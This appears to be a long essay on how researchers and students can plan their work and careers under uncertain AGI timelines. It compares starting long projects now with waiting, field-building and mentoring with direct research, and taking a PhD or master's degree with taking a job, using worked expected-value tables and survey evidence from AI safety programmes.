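The rule is sound for work that more people or better tools can speed up. If ten researchers could write the safety researcher's theory in 2032 as well as she could write it now, she loses little by waiting, and AI may do much of it faster still. But some work, like the battery ageing tests, takes the same time whoever does it. Forethought says that people can't put off all the work useful for a late arrival without losing something. Its examples include supporting candidates for junior political office, who need time to rise to more powerful positions, and building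 an AI safety community in China. Trust between governments, and between regulators and the companies they inspect, also tends to develop slowly.

Suppose a programme of this kind takes seven years and has to finish before AGI arrives. The safety researcher can start today, or spend three years on short-horizon work first and finish in year ten. The table shows her chance of finishing in time.

| | Short view | Broad view | Slow view |
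|---|---|---|---|
| Begins now | 37% | 71% | 88% |
| Begins in three years | 25% | 57% | 80% |
| Share of the chance lost by waiting | 32% | 19% | 9% |

If she waits, she gives up the largest share of the programme's value on the short view, which is also the view on which short-horizon work is most valuable. Waiting can still be right on that view, because she began with only a 37% chance of finishing, and three years of well-aimed work might do far more good than the 12 percentage points she gives up. On the broad view she gives up 14 points, about a fifth of the programme's value, but a short-horizon project could easily make up for that loss.

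Delay does more harm when the work grows by building on itself. If a new research community grows by 25% a year, the top of Forethought's range for effective altruism, starting it three years late makes it about half as large at any later date as it would have been. At 10% a year, it would be about three quarters as large. Ord writes in his essay for Forethought that when he first met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners whom governments seek out, and hiring quickly in 2026 could not have produced them.

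The rule also assumes that people will notice when it is time to switch. Uncertainty about AGI may last until it arrives, so there may never be a year when long-horizon work is obviously next. If AGI always seems about two years away, someone who follows the rule will keep doing short-horizon work. Ord illustrated the alternative to Wiblin with a town threatened by a volcano. He said that a town which might have only a year needs an evacuation plan, because it can't build defences against the lava in that time. But it should also start building them now, because otherwise it will have wasted the extra years if the eruption comes late.

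The safety researcher can start some parts of her theory now and postpone others. The formal proofs can wait, because AI may soon do them faster. But if the theory will matter only once companies agree to test their systems against it, she should start talking to those companies this year, even while she spends most of her time on the detector.

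## Doing research or bringing in other researchers

So far the safety researcher has been choosing among projects she would do herself. She could instead spend part of the year recruiting and training people who would go on to do their own research. The chemist, who had already wondered whether to put her experiments aside and train students, has the same option. Either of them would give up research time now for research that others would do later, if there is time before AGI arrives.

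### The case for building a field first

Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people should build up a field early and leave most of its specialist research until later. He was writing about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) and weighed one reason for delay against four for haste.

The reason to delay research is nearsightedness, meaning that it is hard to tell years ahead which work will matter. A researcher might spend ten years working on how to make self-improving AI safe, then learn that regulation mattered more or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway.

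On the other hand, correcting a field that is heading in the wrong direction helps more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement is also more valuable early, since a new skill is useful in every year that follows. Growth means using labour to obtain more labour, and Ord thought an extra hour of early movement-building could very well produce a hundred hours later. Finally, some research has what Ord called serial depth, meaning it can't be hurried because each stage has to wait for the one before. He was least sure of this reason, because the examples he knew from business needed a lead of only a couple of years.

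Nearsightedness is also less of a problem for people and money than for specific results, because a field can redirect people and money as it learns more. Ord guessed that specific research done now might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early work on growth or direction might produce ten times as much value. He therefore recommended concentrating on field-building and course setting for a decade, then moving towards direct research. He allowed for some early research, partly because a field with no results would struggle to attract academics or funders.

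That schedule depended on having plenty of time. Ord took his dates from a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. The decade he set aside for field-building has now ended. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and on the short view AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within four and a half years. Growth in the field has less time to produce results, and researchers can already experiment on systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. For both reasons, his reasoning now supports a larger share of direct work than it did in 2014.

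In 2026 an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum highlighted its copy of the essay, which came from the Global Priorities Project, and asked whether people had divided their effort well since. One reader thought the movement still lacked the talent and power needed to solve big problems, and had repeatedly taken people and money away from the projects that made it grow. That may be right about the past, but it doesn't settle what to do next, because someone who joined in 2016 could be an experienced researcher today, while someone who joins now won't have ten years' experience by 2030.

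### The multiplier argument

The usual case for field-building is simpler than Ord's. A researcher who spends a few months persuading an equally able friend to join her field nearly doubles her lifetime contribution. This multiplier argument assumes that the research she gives up in those months is worth no more than a second career, and that she can persuade people as able as herself who would otherwise do less useful work.

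In *The haste consideration*, Wage gave an early and extreme version of the argument for recruiting. He thought most people could, in under two years, convince somebody at least as effective as themselves to devote their life to doing good. Someone who spends two years recruiting an equal and then stops does at least as much good as someone who does nothing useful for two years and then works until retirement, because the recruit works those remaining years instead. Wage concluded that the next two years could matter more than all the years after them.

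A short timeline doesn't invalidate this comparison, because AGI would cut both careers short at the same moment, but it does reduce the gain from recruiting someone. Suppose the safety researcher spends two years trying to recruit one researcher who is her equal, and counts only work done before AGI and within ten years. If she succeeds, the recruit adds an average of 3.5 years of work on the short view, 6.0 on the broad view and 7.2 on the slow view. All three exceed the two years she gives up, but to come out ahead she needs at least a 58% chance of succeeding on the short view, 33% on the broad view and 28% on the slow view. Wage's argument therefore depends mainly on how easy it is to persuade other researchers.

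Later experience cast doubt on that premise. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, written nine years later, recalls that effective altruism grew by more than 50% a year around 2010 but only about 10% a year by 2018–2020. Its author found close friends much easier to recruit than acquaintances, and came to think that later recruiting attempts did less good than direct work. The post suggests that the right amount of recruiting might be a month for some students and a year for others.

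An early recruit adds less if the movement's growth later levels off. Reducing Suffering's *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* points out that if a movement eventually reaches everybody who might join, recruiting sooner only makes it reach its full size a few years earlier, or end up modestly larger. This objection is weaker if AGI comes soon, because those few years may be the ones that matter. AI safety may also have room left to grow. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that itself works to build the field, estimates that the number of people working full time on the risks of advanced AI rose from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. Its figure of 3,000% growth works out at more than 50% a year, although it attributes some of the rise to public interest in AI.

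Recruits may also stay committed to an idea that the recruiter later abandons. A reader of the post replied that recruiting can still be better than doing the research oneself. Suppose a year of recruiting yields two years of other people's work on one problem, and the recruiter then discovers a second problem ten times as important. If only a quarter of the recruited effort moves to the new problem, that half-year of work is worth five years on the old one. The post's author partly accepted this, but answered that recruits change their minds very little in practice, and that recruiting takes time the recruiter could have spent thinking. The disagreement depends on how many recruits would switch, and neither of them had data on that.

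### What half a year of mentoring buys

Most field-building is less dramatic than converting an equal. Suppose the safety researcher spends half a year mentoring a newcomer. There is a 20% chance that this produces a researcher the field would not otherwise have had, and that person is half as productive as she is. The expected gain is

researcher-years gained = chance of an extra researcher × relative productivity × expected years of work before AGI

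The first two factors multiply to 0.1. If the newcomer starts useful work after one year and the researcher counts up to year ten, there are nine possible years of work. On average, 48% of those years come before AGI on the short view, 78% on the broad view and 91% on the slow view. The table compares this newcomer with one who needs five years to start useful work. The researcher has spent 0.5 researcher-years in each case.

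| | Short view | Broad view | Slow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful after 1 year: researcher-years gained | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Chance of an extra researcher needed to break even | 23% | 14% | 12% |
| Useful after 5 years: researcher-years gained | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Chance of an extra researcher needed to break even | 57% | 29% | 23% |

Under the broad and slow views, mentoring a quick learner is worth more than the researcher doing her own research, and under the short view it is worth slightly less. Mentoring a slow learner is worth less under all three. Increasing the newcomer's preparation from one year to five reduces the value of mentoring about as much as switching from the slow view to the short one, so she should find out how soon people like this newcomer become useful before she refines her timeline.

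Stopping the count at year ten understates the value of mentoring the slow learner, who would have worked for only five years by then. On the slow view, one more year of work would make up for the time spent mentoring. On the broad view it would take about three more years, and on the short view about thirteen, even if the chance that AGI has arrived stopped rising after year ten. The chemist's student falls between the two cases. If he needs four years before he can work independently, the same calculation gives 0.22 researcher-years on the short view, 0.43 on the broad view and 0.53 on the slow view, so half a year of mentoring him is barely worthwhile on the slow view and not worthwhile on the other two.

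The sum also counts a year of research in 2035 as equal to a year of research in 2027. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on AI safety research and field-building, uses a model for comparing field-building programmes in which research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed, because new research topics often grow exponentially and early contributors have more influence on their direction. At that rate, one year of research now is worth about six years of research done eight years from now. The Center acknowledges the opposite view, that the most useful safety research needs more advanced AI models and better concepts than exist today. Someone who thinks research gains 20% in value each year would value a year of research now the same as 0.23 of a year done eight years from now.

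Applying both rates to the quick learner gives very different results:

| Value of research done a year later | Short view | Broad view | Slow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| The same | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 20% higher | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

At the Center's rate, mentoring returns much less than the half year it takes on every view, but at the opposite rate it returns at least twice that time even on the short view. The safety researcher could therefore learn more about this choice by deciding whether her field needs research most now or later than by spending months improving her forecast. Ord's argument about nearsightedness implied that direct research gains value over time, which is partly why he favoured field-building in 2014, while the Center's argument implies that it loses value. Both effects are real, but the Center's seems stronger for work on today's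 language models, because so few people have worked on many of the problems. The answer could differ for a theory of honesty in systems that nobody has designed yet.

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* estimates the benefit of four student programmes in research years, adjusted for the researchers' ability and the relevance of their topics. The estimates fall by a factor of 20 to 70 after accounting for lower productivity early in a career, people leaving the field and the 20% discount. They fall least for a university group that includes PhD students, who start research soon, and most for a fellowship aimed at high-school students.

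After those cuts, a university group yields 140 adjusted research years per million dollars and undergraduate research stipends yield 340, compared with 170 for funding a research scientist directly for a year. The scientist in that comparison is ten times as able as the average machine-learning researcher and switches from an irrelevant topic to a highly relevant one. With a more ordinary scientist, both student programmes would yield far more than direct funding. The Center describes most of its inputs as first guesses, so it is still unclear whether good field-building yields more than good direct research.

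### Who would have come anyway

The 20% chance in the mentoring calculation is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody can observe what a recruit would have done otherwise. The most cited evidence is a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving's field-building team. The team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Without prompting, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded. A quarter named a university group, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours.

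These answers suggest that field-building changes careers, but we can't get the missing number from them. Coefficient Giving found some of the respondents through the same organisations it was asking about, and people may think of a funder's projects more readily when the funder is asking. The survey also sampled people who had entered the field or were on their way in, so it left out those who attended a university group and then chose a different career. And someone can sincerely call a programme a major influence even if they would have entered the field a year later without it.

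BlueDot Impact, an organisation with seven staff, runs courses on AI safety. Nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people it has reached now have full-time jobs in the field. 80,000 Hours guesses that the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join, which would make BlueDot responsible for nearly 100 careers, or about 14 for each current member of staff. But nobody has measured this effect, and if it were 1%, the total would be about ten careers. That would still be respectable for seven people, but no longer obviously better than doing the work themselves.

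Better evidence comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. At the start of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its 63 participants what they would most likely have been doing otherwise. About 24% said they would have done alignment research without a mentor and 13% with one, while 21% would have worked at a technology company on something else. So over a third were already trying to enter the field, and the programme made them better researchers. That can be valuable, but it counts for less than adding a whole researcher.

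The benefits alumni report raise a similar doubt. In a 2025 MATS survey, 32 respondents credited the fellowship with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only change which applicant gets a job. However, references do help employers choose well.

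The chemist should be even more cautious. A good student who doesn't join her group will probably join another chemistry group, so her mentoring adds only as much as it improves on the training he would have had there. People who join AI safety more often come from unrelated work. The multiplier argument is therefore strongest in small, new fields and weak in an established discipline with more good applicants than places.

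### How soon newcomers become useful

People who run AI safety programmes tend to think that recruits start doing useful work quickly. A member of Coefficient Giving's field-building team says that many recruits, including some university students, do so within a year. She concludes that most field-building would be worthwhile even on very short timelines, except for work with high-school students. Her claim is based on experience rather than a count of everyone who started.

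The MATS survey gives some idea of the delay. Among respondents from the two most recent cohorts it covered, 12 of 33 had published something since the fellowship, compared with about three quarters of those from earlier cohorts. Engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, so the true shares are probably lower. Publication is an imperfect sign of usefulness, since a newcomer could fix an important fault in an AI company's system without writing a paper. But the figures suggest that a delay of one year is realistic for some selected fellows and optimistic for newcomers in general.

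The delay may also be growing. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. They reported that experienced engineers could see when AI had written badly designed code, while junior engineers often accepted it and built on it until somebody had to rewrite the whole thing. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with good judgement about what to research. The report summarises impressions and doesn't quantify them, but it agrees with Kirgis and colleagues' finding that AI agents handled the engineering but lacked judgement.

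A more pessimistic reader of a LessWrong discussion on field-building guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will always be behind the best AI systems in research ability, because AI will improve faster than they can learn. If so, the chance of gaining a useful researcher in the mentoring calculation falls from 20% to 10%. Even the quick learner then returns only 0.21 researcher-years on the short view, 0.35 on the broad view and 0.41 on the slow view, so mentoring is a net loss on all three.

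Another reader answered that people in AI safety achieve very little through their research and most through helping others understand the situation. Newcomers can also use AI to make up for what they don't know. The first reader agreed that the objection applies much less to policy and communication, but thought that people who can't contribute to research would struggle to find mentors and collaborators, who gain nothing from working with them. The "half" is a guess by someone who expects AI to match top experts by 2028, and a person with the slow view has little reason to accept it. Even so, it gives the safety researcher a strong reason to prefer newcomers who already show good judgement, and to be wary of training anybody mainly to write code.

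On the shortest timelines, the type of recruit matters more than the number. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* recommends doing only what has to happen before AGI, and replacing plans like "do X so that I can do Y later" with doing Y now. In November 2026, its author changed their median estimate for AGI to about the end of 2027. Somebody certain of that date would have no use for a newcomer who needs a year of preparation, but could still gain from persuading an experienced security engineer to change jobs in January. The author isn't certain, though, and still acknowledges bets on longer timelines but gives them less weight.

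### Too few mentors

Persuading more people to apply helps only if somebody can train and employ them. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers. With that many applicants, recruiting one more mostly changes who gets a place, while a researcher who agrees to mentor adds a place.

MATS found the same shortage in its interviews. Organisations had money to hire but too few senior people to supervise, so they looked for candidates who needed almost no supervision and relied heavily on references from colleagues they trusted. This limits how fast the field can grow, because newcomers don't relieve the shortage until they are experienced enough to mentor others. It also weakens the hope behind Cotton-Barratt's growth model that work done today will keep attracting more work.

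80,000 Hours disagrees that a long queue means the field has enough applicants. It argues that the best people are far more productive than the rest, and that the gap between an employer's first and second choices is often large, so finding one exceptional candidate is worth a lot. It also reports a shortage of people to run the programmes. One policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Two field-building organisations estimated that about 2,000 people would train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, and only about 300 for other roles.

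These accounts are consistent if the field is short of senior researchers and managers. A student who organises another introductory reading group may add little, while an experienced researcher who supervises, or someone who can run a fellowship, may add a great deal. The safety researcher is already experienced, so she should value an hour of mentoring above an hour of general outreach.

Mentoring inside a good programme also takes her much less than half a year. Participants in the 2023–24 MATS programme reported that their mentors spent an average of three hours a week (median two) communicating with each of them. Over the ten weeks of the main research phase, that average comes to 30 hours. Even if reading drafts and choosing applicants tripled that, the total would be under 5% of a working year. A quick learner half as productive as she is would then make up for her time on the short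 view if the chance of gaining an extra researcher were just over 2%.

This low figure leaves out what other people contribute. MATS provided offices, housing and staff who met participants every week, and a partner organisation paid stipends, so the field as a whole put in much more than the mentor did. Of the mentors, 95% said that time spent on one more participant would have come out of their own projects. Mentors also judged that 77% of the participants they assessed could be first author of a paper at a top conference within a year, but this is a forecast by people who had chosen and taught those participants.

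### Recruits who make AI more powerful

Some people learn about AI through safety programmes and then take jobs making it more capable. Few of the alumni that MATS has traced have done so. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and heard from 72 of them (46%). It identified three who were working on capabilities, two of whom had replied too late to be included in its statistics. A member of its staff has since said that eight alumni are employed in safety for every one in capabilities.

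If MATS produces eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, and none of the nine would have entered either field otherwise, it does net good unless a capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. Defenders of MATS think a capabilities researcher does far less harm than a safety researcher does good, because capabilities research already has many more people, so one more makes less difference. Some of the nine would have joined an AI company without the programme.

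Critics doubt that job titles show how much harm researchers do, because research that makes today's systems more obedient also makes them easier to sell and may do nothing to control much more powerful ones. One reader of the LessWrong discussion argued that earlier efforts to recruit people worried about AI had contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies are counted, field-building was probably harmful overall. Others replied that the count must then include the movement that now warns about those companies. Without it, they argued, the world might face the same technology a little later but much less prepared.

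Nobody can rerun history to settle this, but the safety researcher can decide whom to train and where to encourage them to work without judging the whole movement. One commenter, who expects some field-building to be very good and some very bad, asks whether it puts people in jobs that reward building more powerful AI or in jobs that reward helping others see the situation accurately. If she applied that test, she would hesitate to prepare students for general engineering jobs at AI companies, but not to train somebody to evaluate those companies' systems.

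### Projects that train people

The half year in the mentoring calculation is based on her stopping her own research while she teaches. She often doesn't need to, because newcomers learn research by doing it. MATS found that one of the most common benefits its mentors reported was progress on their own projects. 80,000 Hours notes that an academic can spend most of her time on research and still train dozens of students if she takes teaching seriously.

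Routine research is well suited to teaching a new researcher on the job. In the electrolyte study, a student can run the tenth test after watching the first nine, and the chemist can tell from earlier results whether his look right. Suppose teaching him this way adds ten weeks, or about 0.2 of a year, to the study. Mentoring him separately for half a year was worth the time only on the slow view, but teaching him through the experiments also gets the study done and is worth the extra time on all three views. On the short view it is only just worth it, gaining 0.22 researcher-years for 0.2 spent.

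AI could undo this arrangement, because the standard analysis that laboratories give beginners is also the work they can most easily give to AI. The chemist could have her student analyse the first few batches by hand, then check AI's analysis of the rest for mistakes. He would get some practice at judging AI's work, which the organisations MATS interviewed said junior people lacked.

Direct work can build a field in other ways too. A clear result gives newcomers something to extend, and a public dataset or test lets people the researcher has never met start contributing. Ryan Greenblatt, who does technical research himself, thinks the two kinds of work support each other and that people doing direct research should spend more time on field-building.

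This gives the safety researcher another reason to prefer the lie detector over the theory. The detector needs many small experiments on existing AI systems. A newcomer could run several of these, and she could check them in an afternoon. The theory offers a beginner much less to do, and she would find it harder to judge his work. If two projects are otherwise close in value, she should choose the one she can share, and recruit her first student before she starts so that he can learn from the whole project.

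## Choosing a plan: degrees, long projects and when to change course

The student whom the safety researcher hopes to recruit is finishing a physics degree and wants to work on AI safety. He could take a job testing today's AI systems for dangerous behaviour, spend a few years as a software engineer before moving into safety, or start a PhD. He could also accept her offer to run experiments for the lie detector and learn research on the job. The best choice depends on when AGI arrives, which he doesn't know.

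### Comparing plans across arrival dates

He can compare the plans in five steps:

1. List the plans he could actually start, including any that combine parts of others.
2. Divide the future into a few periods in which AGI might arrive, and take the chance of each from his timeline.
3. Estimate how much good each plan would do if AGI arrived in each period.
4. Multiply each estimate by the chance of that period, and add up the results for each plan.
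5. Choose the plan with the highest total, then write down when he will look again and what would change his mind.

The third step takes the most judgement. His estimates should already allow for results that come too late and for work that AI will soon do faster, so he shouldn't discount the totals for early arrival afterwards. The units don't matter, because he is only comparing plans with one another. Suppose he settles on these figures, which are invented:

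| Good done by each plan | AGI within 3 years | AGI in 3 to 10 years | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing job | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Engineering first | 1 | 11 | 5 |
| PhD | 0 | 5 | 18 |
| Research post | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The short view gives the three periods chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, so the research post is worth 0.4 × 7 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.25 × 9, or about 7.9. The same calculation for every plan and timeline gives:

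| Expected good | Short view | Broad view | Slow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing job | 5.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Engineering first | 5.5 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| PhD | 6.3 | 11.9 | 15.3 |
| Research post | 7.9 | 8.5 | 8.8 |

He should take the post on the short view and start the PhD on the other two. If he is undecided between the short view and the broad one, the post is better only if he gives the short view at least 68% of the weight.

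Researchers outside AI safety may find it easier to list cases by what AI can do than by date. Andrews (2026) does this in *Some Thoughts on AI and Research*, written for his economics PhD students at MIT. In his first case, AI does every intellectual task better than people. In the second, it becomes excellent at what it now does passably, such as coding and proofs, but stays poor at something else, perhaps choosing problems. In the third, which he finds implausible, progress stops a little above today's level. He argues that the first case should have little influence on which research skills to learn, because none would be worth much if it happened.

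That argument works for skills but less well for results. If AI outdid every chemist, her training in statistics and synthesis would both lose their value, but her battery ageing records would keep more of their value than her electrolyte recipe would. The first case also matters to anyone deciding whether to stay in research. Andrews mentions the advice to earn as much as possible now instead, but says he is even less qualified to advise on that.

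### Planning for a single scenario

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, proposed a quicker rule in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*. ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value.) For each of 2027, 2032 and 2042, people write down how likely they think AGI is to arrive that year and the plan they would follow if they were certain it would. They estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe if AGI did arrive in its year, multiply that by the year's probability, and work towards the plan with the highest result.

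Kidd was worried about newcomers who became convinced that AGI was near and dropped everything for projects they didn't yet have the skills to do well. His rule can show them that a later scenario deserves their effort even if it is less likely, because they could do so much more in it. But the rule ignores what a plan does in the other scenarios. Here it is applied to the student's figures on the short view:

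| Plan | Scenario it is best for | Kidd's product | Expected good over all dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing job | Within 3 years | 0.40 × 10 = 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Engineering first | 3 to 10 years | 0.35 × 11 = 3.9 | 5.5 |
| PhD | Later or never | 0.25 × 18 = 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Research post | None | Not considered | 7.9 |

The rule picks the PhD, which does no good in the scenario the student considers most likely. It excludes the research post, which does fairly well on every date but isn't the best plan for any single one. Kidd suggests that risk-averse people might blend their plans, which is why his title has a "~" before "argmax". But the student doesn't have to be risk-averse to prefer the post, since it has the highest expected value. The rule is more useful for listing plans than for choosing among them, because people who imagine being certain that AGI will arrive in 2027 may think of options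 they would otherwise have avoided.

The rule can also make someone work for a future they don't expect. One commenter on Kidd's post imagined a person who would do eight times as much good if AGI came late, but thought an early arrival seven times as likely. Under the rule, that person should prepare for the late arrival, by a margin of only 8 to 7. The commenter thought the resulting mental conflict could make such preparation counterproductive. A difference that small is also well within the error of the estimates.

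Another commenter pointed out that people's plans affect how much they learn before they next reconsider. Someone certain of a date has no reason to gather evidence about other dates, or about how well they would do if AGI arrived then, so plans made under imagined certainty don't include gathering that evidence. Frequently revisiting the decision doesn't help much if the plan produces no new evidence.

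The student could use the research post to find out whether research suits him. Suppose the PhD's 6.3 on the short view is the average of two equally likely values, 12 if research suits him and 0.6 if it doesn't. If six months in the post were enough to find out, he could then start the PhD if research suits him and stay in the post if it doesn't. Assuming the post is worth 7.9 either way, this plan is worth about 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 7.9, or 10, minus whatever he loses by starting the PhD late. The plan is better than committing to either option now, provided that loss is less than about 2.

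He can't explore forever. A third commenter suggested spending about 37% of the available time exploring, based on a mathematical rule for choosing the best of a series of options when you can't go back to one you rejected. With 15 years until the commenter's median date for AGI, that allows five or six years. The commenter noted that counting four earlier years as a software engineer would leave only three more years, and also counting a computer science degree would leave less than one. Careers also usually let people go back to an earlier option, so the rule doesn't fit them well. It seems more sensible to explore for as long as the next few months could still change the decision.

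### A master's degree, calculated three ways

In *Timelines to what?*, Levin considers someone who could take an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree in public policy. He assumes the degree would make them 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036 and make no difference after that, because the rest of their CV would matter more.

If they plan for transformative AI to arrive at the end of 2033, the two options tie. The job gives them seven years of work, while the degree leaves five years, each worth 1.4 ordinary ones, which also makes seven. But this assumes they know the date. Levin therefore weights each period by the importance of the decisions about AI that people will make during it, and then also by leverage, using the shares described earlier.

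| Method | Start work now | Take the degree |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival at the end of 2033 | 7 | 5 × 1.4 = 7 |
| Weighted by importance of decisions | 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 | 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 |
| Weighted by leverage as well | 44 + 24 + 19 = 87 | 1.4 × (24 + 19) = 60 |

The years after 2036 drop out, since the degree no longer matters by then. The degree wins narrowly when only the importance of decisions counts, because most of the important decisions come after graduation. It loses badly once leverage counts too. To break even, it would have to make its holder about 102% more effective, instead of 40%. (Without Levin's rounding, the figure is exactly 100%.)

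The result depends mainly on the leverage of the two years spent studying. Levin assumes that work before 2029 has three times the leverage of work in the following eight years, but a factor of 1.2 would produce a tie. Nobody can estimate leverage precisely enough to tell 1.2 from 1. Someone who thinks the early years count only slightly more should therefore decide on other grounds, such as whether the jobs they want require the degree.

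Levin also assumes that the student does nothing useful for two years. If they could do some policy work during the degree, it would break even on his leverage weights if they were about 60% as effective while studying as they would have been in the job. Extending the benefit beyond 2036 helps less, because even if it never faded, the degree would have to make them about 79% more effective to break even. Levin doesn't claim that nobody should take a master's, but he is on a four-year leave from his own and probably won't return.

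### Starting a PhD and finishing one

The best-known public argument against long degrees comes from Jad Tarifi, a former AI leader at Google. He told Fore (2025), in *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste of time*, that law and medical degrees take so long that AI will have caught up by graduation, and that people who pursue a PhD are throwing away years of their lives. None of the three timelines supports that much confidence. Even on the short view, there is a 45% chance that AGI won't arrive during a five-year degree.

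*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) takes almost the opposite position. Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, thought people would learn more by asking how well a particular PhD suited them than by studying forecasts. PhDs differ in how much guidance the supervisor gives, how closely the group works together, and whether the job the student wants afterwards requires a PhD. Many people shouldn't do a PhD on any timeline, because it can be extremely hard intellectually and emotionally.

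Lawsen tested this with a Metaculus forecast with a median of July 2027. It gave a 41% chance that AGI was more than six years away and a 9% chance that it already existed by the question's criteria. If work done after AGI is worthless, delaying a career by six years would leave it with 41/91, or 45%, of its value. A PhD that made the student a little more than twice as effective would be worth the delay. Lawsen warned against taking such forecasts literally and said the true uncertainty was wider.

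A PhD only partly delays research, because students do some during the degree. Lawsen compares it to an entry-level research job, although in the United States the first year or two may be mostly classes. The next table shows how much more effective someone must be each year with a degree to make up for the time it takes. It counts only work done before AGI and within ten years, and the last column shows the result if AGI were impossible.

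| Remaining study | Short view | Broad view | Slow view | No AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year, no useful work meanwhile | 22% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| 2 years, no useful work meanwhile | 51% | 32% | 28% | 25% |
| 5 years, no useful work meanwhile | 200% | 133% | 112% | 100% |
| 5 years, 70% as much useful work as in a job | 60% | 40% | 34% | 30% |

Stopping at year ten makes the five-year degrees look worse than they are, since most people work for decades after a PhD. The table still supports Lawsen on the broad and slow views, because the possibility of AGI raises the requirement much less than the lack of useful work during the degree does. On the short view, the requirement is twice what it would be without AGI. A good or bad supervisor could easily make that much difference, so a student with the short view has to consider both the forecast and the supervisor.

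One reader replied that estimated AGI dates had come closer, so fewer people should probably do PhDs, and candidates should need a better fit than before. The reader worried that Lawsen's advice would push more people into PhDs. Lawsen doubted that a community should decide how many people belong in each career and then fill the places. But the reader's point doesn't require central planning. If AGI becomes more likely to arrive before graduation, each candidate's case for a PhD is slightly weaker, and those who were only just in favour should decide against one.

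Another reader said Lawsen had left out leverage. AI safety was growing by at least 40% a year, and the reader expected growth of 10% to 20% when the main danger came. An extra year of work now could therefore be worth 3 to 10 years a decade later. The reader suggested that people who gave equal chances to early, middle and late arrival might put about 70% of their effort into the early case. Growth of 10% to 20% for ten years multiplies a field by only 2.6 to 6.2, so the top of the reader's range depends on the 40% growth lasting for some time.

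In reply, Lawsen noted that a PhD removes the least experienced years of a career instead of delaying every year. Graduates may enter at a higher level, and experienced research leaders may become more valuable if a growing field consists mostly of newcomers. People working shortly before AGI will also know more about what it looks like. These are good reasons to give early years less weight in a PhD calculation, but neither side measured how much less. Lawsen agreed that a fuller model should include the effect of growth.

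PhDs can also be a slow way to learn, and this argument against them depends less on AGI dates. People learn quickly when they soon find out whether they were right. A PhD project can take months or years, and the student may have one meeting a week with a supervisor who isn't an expert in the topic. In a company or non-profit, a newcomer usually gets more frequent feedback and can learn from a whole team. Many employers in machine learning also care more about evidence of good work than about a degree. Academic groups rarely have enough computing power to train the largest models, which especially matters if AGI comes soon from systems like today's.

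This case is weaker in chemistry, where many research jobs require a PhD and university laboratories have the equipment. Even in AI safety, a good mentor matters more than the type of institution. A PhD also provides several years of funding and the freedom to pursue ideas that may turn out to be bad, which is one way people learn to recognise good ones. Someone who can get a research job or fellowship with a good mentor should usually try that first, but someone who would otherwise work alone may learn faster in a PhD.

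A student with a year left in her degree should usually finish it, unless it would add almost nothing to her work or she would lose a rare and urgent opportunity. She gives up one more year of research and gets the whole qualification, so even on the short view, finishing is worthwhile if the degree makes her at least 22% more effective. If she can do useful research at 70% of her normal rate while she finishes, that threshold falls below 7%. The four years she has already spent shouldn't affect the decision, because she can't get them back. If her university allows a leave of absence, she may be able to take an urgent opportunity without giving up the degree.

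She can still change how she uses her remaining time. Andrews advises his students to experiment with the best AI models and to learn to check their output, because it can be wrong in ways only an expert would notice. From the third year, he wants students of economic methods to attend at least one lunch talk and one seminar on applied research every week, so they learn what problems other economists have. He would have recommended the talks anyway but expects them to be more valuable now.

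### Different plans from the same forecast

If a hundred people read the same forecasts, adopted the short view and filled in the student's table with the same numbers, they would all choose the same plan, and the hundredth person would add much less than the first. This is one predictable problem with everyone following Kidd's rule, a possibility he asks his readers to consider.

The hundred people can use a simple model to divide their effort. Suppose, as in Cotton-Barratt's models, that each doubling of the work on a scenario adds the same chance of success. If a scenario has probability p and x people preparing for it, one more person raises the overall chance of success by an amount proportional to p/x. That chance is highest when p/x is the same for every scenario, because otherwise moving someone to a scenario with a higher p/x would raise it. On the short view, 40 of the hundred should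 therefore prepare for early arrival, 35 for middle and 25 for late. A scenario should get a larger share if success in it is worth more or work on it has more leverage.

Once people have divided themselves among the scenarios this way, an extra person adds about as much by preparing for one as for another, so personal fit should decide who does what. A security engineer with twenty years' experience might be useful to an AI company next month. A first-year undergraduate probably wouldn't be, so he gives up little by preparing for 2035. Even if they agree on the forecast, both can be right to choose different plans.

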